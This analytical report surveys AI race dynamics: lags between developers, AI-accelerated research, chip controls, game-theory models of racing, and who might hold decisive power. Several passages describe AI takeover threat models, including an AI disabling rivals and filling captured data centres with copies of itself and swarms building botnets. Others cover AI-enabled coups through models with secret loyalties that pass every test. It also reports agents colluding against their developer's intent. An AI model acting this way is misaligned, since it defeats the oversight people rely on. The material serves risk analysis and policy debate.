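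Each company's share of computing power is harder to establish, because developers rent much of what they use and do not publish how much that is. Anthropic, for example, trains on chips owned by Amazon and Google, which also build competing models. A very large data centre also does not guarantee the best model. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre was Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company, with about 946 megawatts of computing equipment according to Epoch. That company's models were not involved in the autumn's changes at the top of the rankings.

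Epoch AI's data on individual models from 2025 show how loosely training compute and capability were connected.

| Model | Version released | Training compute, relative to DeepSeek-R1 | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 1 | 139.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning | February 2025 | 8 | 139.1 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 88 | 138.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 125 | 145.8 |

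Grok 3 used 88 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored slightly lower. Grok 4 used 125 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 and was ahead by about six points, or five months of progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that each further tenfold increase in compute improves a model less, which is one reason the extra compute made so little difference. DeepSeek could also learn from published research and from other companies' models, and its total does not include the compute used to train those models.

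Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their owners had. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests this could change if closed developers gain an advantage by continually training models on feedback from their users. A developer that publishes weights for others to run sees much less of that feedback. This is the same mechanism as Sytsma's development flywheel, in which wider use improves the technology.

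### What chip controls have done

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, changing the rules several times. Chinese developers could legally avoid the restrictions by renting the same chips in other countries, but the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule now requires licences for chips that supply these developers with significant computing power. Moonshot reportedly expects to make major releases half as often if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely.

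Releasing models less often would lengthen a developer's lag even if each new model got as close to the leaders as before. Suppose a developer is two months behind on the day of each release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Minor updates would narrow the gap somewhat, but a developer with less compute would also find it harder to get within two months of the leaders.

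Chinese chips could soften the effect of the controls. aicentral reports in *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* that Zhipu trained GLM-5, a competitive open-weight model, entirely on Huawei chips, although DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on them. The November rule is too recent to have affected any model now on sale. So far, controls have helped preserve a large American lead in compute but have not produced a similarly large lead in capability.

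### Whether AI research is starting to speed itself up

Compute could matter more once AI does much of the research, because a company with more chips could then run more AI researchers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this estimate on ratings by its own models, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact figure.

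Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for this speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

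People still direct most of the research and use AI as an assistant. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Speeding up individuals also does not speed up a whole company by the same amount, partly because researchers still have to wait for experiments.

The doubling is also uncertain. METR warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI also found that AI progress sped up after reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that tasks whose answers are hard to verify might not show the same change. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the study.

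OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar trend. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

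In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's results to revise the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than give it up and employ the best human researchers in the world. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such an AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

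The forecasters' simpler methods extend recent trends and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A fuller model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up this November. But even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, that model had given such a speed-up a chance of less than 4%, so it had already been wrong about the present. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expectations had hardly changed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that progress is speeding up but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly less than even.

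### Why faster progress need not mean a longer lead

A developer's lead grows only if its research speeds up more than its rivals' does. Suppose AI makes the leader 1.7 times as fast and a rival 1.4 times as fast. In a year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 20.4 months at the old pace, and the rival makes 16.8 months' worth. The leader has gained 3.6 months of old-pace progress, which the rival could cover in about two and a half months at its new speed. If AI did not help the rival, the leader would gain 8.4 months.

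The public record does not yet show such a divergence. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, although Anthropic was speeding up during those months. Two releases are a small sample, but OpenAI and Google also stayed close to Anthropic.

Faster progress would still make the same lag more dangerous, because capability could double more often in that time. At 14 points a year, a 64-day lag equals about two and a half points. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lag would equal about 25 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2.

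Differences in compute might also start to affect research speed directly. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day. A developer with a fifth as many chips could not give as many researchers this much help, even if its models were equally good.

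### The falling price of capability

The price of any fixed level of capability is dropping fast, which helps followers. Mozilla found that the price of performance similar to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in the three years to 2026, or almost fourfold a year. Epoch estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls much faster, by about 13-fold a year. At Epoch's rate, someone who can pay only a hundredth of what the first users paid per answer has to wait about 21 months for the same performance.

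These are the costs of running a model, not of developing one. They suggest that a leader cannot keep any particular ability scarce for long, though a leader with more chips can still run more copies. Cheap access to last year's abilities would therefore help a weaker party's economy, or its defence against ordinary criminals, more than its chances against an opponent with this year's best model.

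### Models that nobody outside can test

Public rankings leave out models that developers keep to themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not yet released when METR studied them. Including new internal models raised the measured speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

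The real lag between two developers is the public lag, plus the time the leader holds back its model, minus the time the follower holds back its own. For example, if the follower releases a model two months after the leader released a matching one, but the leader had held its model back for three months and the follower for one, the real lag is four months. Sometimes developers never release their strongest version to the public. OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, to approved security customers. For the argument that a leader could seize a rival's productive capacity, a lead in finding software flaws matters more than a lead in general scores, and it may be the easiest lead to hide.

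Outsiders also have to trust the few people who have had inside access. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If he is right, rivals could copy the methods behind Anthropic's acceleration, and its lead depends partly on secrecy. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the company's mid-July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

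### Signs that a lead was widening

Several measurements would show whether the leaders were starting to pull away:

- The lag at release would grow over several successive models from the same followers, on private tests as well as public ones.
- One company would hold first place for many months, even after its main rivals had released new models.
- Assessors using METR's methods at several companies would find that research was speeding up much more at the leader than elsewhere.
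- Developers would keep their best models private for longer, while the internal models improved faster than the ones on sale.
- A company's share of the compute used for research would rise along with its share of new discoveries.

Outsiders can already track how far models trail the leader at release and when first place changes hands, and neither measure shows a lasting shift so far. The other signs depend on data that companies control. OpenAI argues that AI laboratories should be required to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Such a rule in the United States would make American companies easier to compare with one another, but measuring their lead over China would require similar data from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

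## Who would hold the power, and would it be safer for one party to lead?

The danger from a decisive lead depends on who holds it. A state might use it to dominate other countries, a few people inside a state or company might use it to take over their country, and an AI system with its own aims might leave no human in charge. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees two major risks: people losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power.

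Precautions against one danger can make another worse. A leader far ahead of its rivals has time to make its AI safe, but nobody could stop it from misusing that AI. Several equal rivals could restrain one another, but they would have more reason to hurry.

### A state

A state with a decisive lead would mainly threaten foreigners, who cannot vote its government out. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that Americans who favour a race tend to assume American dominance would be good. He separates this assumption from three other claims: that AI could provide such dominance at all, that the United States could achieve it soon, and that racing would still be its best choice once rivals had reacted.

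Even someone who trusts the present government has to consider its successors. If each new government had a 10% chance of abusing the advantage, the chance that at least one of the next ten would abuse it is about 65%. Elections and courts normally limit what a bad government can do, but so much power might corrupt its holders and weaken the democracy they meant to protect.

Great strength does not guarantee control. Mateusz notes that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. These wars suggest that a state may be unable to impose its will without doing more harm than its own citizens will accept. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have driven off outsiders with Stone Age weapons. The island is weak evidence, because India forbids visits and has little to gain from conquering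 it.

### A small group inside a state or company

Seizing a country by force requires soldiers who will obey, officials who will keep working and technicians who will run the networks, and many of these people can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha commandos to storm the Russian parliament building. The commandos refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has an 80% chance of cooperating, the chance that all 20 do is about 1%.

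Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and technicians. A very small group, or even one person, might then take over an established democracy. Davidson begins an interview about the report, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), by explaining how people stage coups without AI.

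The report identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. A president or general could create a loyal workforce by replacing people with AI systems that follow only that leader's orders. Each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money, but the leader would then need fewer people to cooperate.

A secret loyalty is harder to notice. The head of an AI company, or a spy who can tamper with its training, could build a model that passes every test but serves one person. An army might then install it in thousands of weapons. Because AI models increasingly help build their successors, the loyalty might also pass from one model to the next.

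If only a few people had exclusive access to AI that was far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, they could use it to build up their power until they could stage a coup. Developers already restrict access to some of their models. Those models could not overthrow a government, but developers might restrict a more capable one to equally few people.

Davidson and his coauthors want AI developers to forbid their models from helping with coups, enforce that ban, test the models for secret loyalties and give several independent parties access to the strongest systems. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical work from several suppliers. If one supplier's systems had a secret loyalty, the other suppliers' systems could resist them.

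One objection is that armies and ministries adopt new technology slowly, and that the robots of 2026 cannot replace soldiers. This makes a coup by robots unlikely for some years, but it is weaker evidence against a coup that relies on hacking and persuasion. The safeguards also carry risks. Wider access to the strongest AI could help terrorists and criminals, so it would be safer to extend it to courts, legislators and auditors than to the public. AI systems that put the law above their operators' orders may be hard to correct when they misread the law, and a leader who controls the legislature can change the law they obey.

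Other critics think AI itself is more likely to seize power than any group of people, but the two dangers are connected. Plotters who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would have to trust it, and would have few people left to help restrain it. If its aims differed from theirs, it could keep the power they had gathered. Preventing such coups would also remove one way AI could take over.

### An AI system that no one controls

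A state with a decisive advantage could put the rest of the world under its rule. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". People could not vote it out, or outlive it as they sometimes can a dictator.

An AI with aims of its own would have reason to act against other AIs. More computing power and protection from being switched off would help it achieve almost any aim. A rival AI could compete for the same resources, expose the first AI's plans or help people to stop it. Disabling the rival would remove that threat, and taking over its data centres would also give the first AI more computing power. Cortés needed tens of thousands of local allies to take Tenochtitlan, but an AI could fill a captured data centre with copies of itself.

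In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would also see people as a source of future rivals, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different aims. The first would therefore want to stop other developers before they finished. The same incentive can lead a state into preventive war, and it might push an AI to act before it was sure of winning.

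Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument depends on a sudden leap in ability that the book does too little to establish. If AI improves gradually, people will meet many weaker AIs first and can learn from their failures. They could also use some AIs to watch others. Hugging Face did something like this in July, when it used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack on its servers.

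The evidence so far supports Collier on gradual progress, since the leading developers have stayed within months of one another. The evidence on using AIs as guards is less encouraging, because OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another contrary to what the company intended. Models from different companies might cooperate less readily, although distillation and similar training data make them more alike.

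In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of this kind might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a network would be useful for attacking, hiding and earning money, but most of its computers could not run a leading AI model. To multiply, the swarm would have to capture data centres, whose owners could notice and cut the power.

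### How a race trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why developers might take such risks. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

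Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 2. One team has a capability of 1.5 and the other has 1.2. How careful they are depends on what they know.

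- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** If a team lowers its safety slightly from 1, its chance of winning rises by half that amount, but so does its chance of winning and causing a disaster. It gains nothing, so both teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each does best to set its safety at half its capability, which gives 0.75 and 0.6. The stronger team wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
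- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The weaker team will cut its precautions to overtake unless this would make disaster certain. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.3, the gap between them. The chance of disaster is 70%.

If the weaker team's capability were only 0.4, the gap would be 1.1 and the stronger team could take every precaution even with full information. Full information is most dangerous when rivals are nearly level, as the leading AI companies are now. The next table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities.

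| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually raise the risk because each has less to lose by cutting precautions. A team that cuts a precaution endangers its own chance of winning, which is 50% when there are two equal teams but only 20% when there are five.

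Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it if skill matters much more than haste and teams know only their own capabilities. With capabilities from 0 to 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the best of five teams is more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions and still win. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. Halving it in the two-team example with full information cuts the average risk from 42% to 23%.

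The result about information does not hold in every later model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. The two results are compatible. The 2013 model has no agreement to check, so a team uses what it learns about its rival only to race. But if two developers have agreed to go slowly, each has to know whether the other is doing so.

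Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that each team chooses its best strategy, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. People who fell behind took more risks. This suggests that a follower may be the most reckless competitor, although a laboratory game cannot reproduce what a government or company stands to lose.

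### When the leader pauses and the follower sprints

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit, so a disaster can be worse than losing. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper finds four possible stable patterns: both race, both pause, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the follower races, which it calls Subversion.

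A simple version with invented numbers produces all four. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth minus some multiple of a safe win. A winner that has raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The leader has a 90% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, 60% if only the follower races, and 98% if only the leader races. Equal rivals each have a 50% chance if they make the same choice, and one that races alone has an 85% chance.

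| Cost of a catastrophe | Equal rivals | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause if they trust each other | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 6 | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause |
| 15 | Both pause | Both pause |

At a cost of 3, the leader doesn't take the extra risk of sprinting because it will probably win anyway. The follower has only a 10% chance of winning if it also pauses, but a 40% chance if it sprints. A clear lead therefore makes the leader more careful, but not the follower.

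### Whether a leader can spend its lead on caution

Amodei argues in his essay that a responsible leader should use some of its lead to work on safety. He says slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show how powerful AI might go wrong. Today's models offer plenty to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists some of the work he has in mind, such as interpretability (understanding what happens inside AI models) and longer testing.

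Amodei proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

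According to the summary of Amodei's essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at about seven months, or perhaps nine counting models that American companies have not released. Both figures are shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

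But a leader that slows down also gives its followers less to copy. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that America's advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap for Chinese developers. It concludes that limits on American companies' compute or research methods would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. If American companies only waited longer to sell their models, the true gap might widen.

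Gan's model of copying shows how this could work. Suppose the follower's own research runs at 40% of the leader's speed and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at six months. If the leader slows to 70% of its old speed, the gap shrinks and settles at three months. Over three years, the leader does work that would have taken about 25 months at its old speed, so it gains almost 11 months for safety work and loses three months of its lead. The follower overtakes only if its own research runs faster than the leader's reduced pace, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how fast their research runs.

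Some precautions may also cause very little delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that America's compute advantage, then about tenfold, gave it a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. That argument applies better to testing and reporting than to a deliberate slowdown.

Amodei also has an interest in who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial races are harmful but points out that Anthropic is currently winning this one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect large developers from new competitors. Both are good reasons to let governments write the rules, but slowing down could still reduce the danger.

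A more basic problem with leading in order to be careful is that it can intensify the race. Amodei acknowledges that a company can raise other companies' standards more effectively when it is ahead, but that this also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to raise standards, which pushes others to race too. He thinks it could raise them from second place. In the 2013 model, a safe team that enters the race still adds a competitor and may lead the others to take fewer precautions.

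The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reads the essay as a case of Subversion, in which the leader slows down and relies on export controls to keep the follower from taking advantage. It argues that in the model a follower stops racing when it takes the risk of catastrophe more seriously, not when it has fewer chips. This understates the effect of chips, because a follower with too few may see no chance of overtaking the leader. But in the table, raising the harm the follower expects from a catastrophe from 3 to 6 is enough to make it pause. Sharing evidence about AI accidents might therefore protect the leader as much as export controls do, and it would not reduce the leader's supply of chips.

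### Whether racing is worth the risk

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains how a Chinese lead would turn into military domination. Different countries might lead in mathematics, hacking, robots and factory automation. The important question is whether one side can do something the other cannot defend against, on a large scale and for long enough to exploit it.

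Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same AI as an obedient weapon when it discusses China. He adds that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, which could lead it to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. Amodei could reply to the first objection that both outcomes are possible and that a state should prepare for each. He does say that Chinese projects would also risk losing control. The second objection is harder to answer, because American safety measures would do little to reassure a rival that fears domination.

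*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. It argues that a decisive advantage for the winner is doubtful, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger lead, but it would also raise the chance that people lose control of the AI, in which case the winning state would not hold the advantage.

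Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Testing is also much less useful if a developer that finds a dangerous ability won't stop for fear of falling behind.

The paper presents its argument as a payoff table. Each entry below shows what one state gets. Where an entry has two figures, the first follows the usual argument for racing and the second is the paper's revision.

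| | Rival does not race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State does not race | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

With the original figures, the state should race whatever its rival does. With the revised figures, it gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if the rival races. So if its choice had no effect on the rival, any doubt about what the rival would do would be a reason to race.

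The argument therefore depends on one side's restraint making the other more likely to hold back, as its authors recognise. On the revised figures, if racing would make the rival certain to race, holding back is better as long as the chance of the rival racing anyway is below two thirds. They caution that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so the two-thirds threshold is just an illustration. They think China was not in an all-out race for AGI when they wrote, and Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. If this is right, an American race could lead China to start racing too.

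This argument is also in tension with Amodei's. If theft keeps leads short, nobody can easily gain a decisive advantage, but a careful leader also has little time to work on safety before rivals catch up. Better security would lengthen the lead, which would help an irresponsible leader as much as a responsible one.

### Several balanced powers

If nobody can be trusted with a decisive lead, it may be safer for several states or companies to stay roughly level. No group could then turn a coup in one country into control of the world, and people could leave a badly governed country for a better one. If one developer's AI escaped, others would have AI of similar quality to fight it. Davidson and his coauthors apply the same idea on a smaller scale when they recommend buying military AI from several suppliers.

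In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, ran nine polls about who should control advanced AI. In all nine, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolize it. The respondents were his online followers, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

With more developers, there can be more accidents. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance a year of losing control of its AI, and one uncontained escape is a catastrophe. Over ten years, the risk of catastrophe is about 18% with one developer and 64% with five. If the other developers could contain three out of four escapes, the risk with five would fall to about 22%. A balance of power among several developers could therefore be almost as safe on this measure as a single careful leader, but only if containment usually works and competition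 does not make each developer more careless.

States of equal strength may also fight. Mateusz expects that a race that gave neither side a decisive advantage could lead to a stand-off like the Cold War, with wars between the rivals' allies and a risk of escalation. Rendall and colleagues add that governments might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time in a crisis. They also point out that inspectors can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. *Against racing to AGI* warns that even without a war, competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they controlled little.

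Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rival teams merge, which would end the race between them. But a merged project would have a monopoly, and a few people at the top might have exclusive access to its AI. The partners could reduce this danger by requiring several governments to approve any use of the strongest models and by letting each government inspect the training for secret loyalties. Governments that distrust one another would have good reason to check carefully, though the same distrust might keep them from joining.

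Rivals can cooperate on narrower problems without merging. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, at the height of the Cold War. The New Indian Express notes that the treaty did not cover underground tests, which the two countries could not reliably detect from a distance. A limit on how fast AI improves itself would also be hard to verify, since outsiders cannot see what a data centre's chips are doing.

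In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help one country contain the other's escaped AI if the developer notices the escape and reports it quickly. OpenAI was slow to do both in the Australian Medicare breach.
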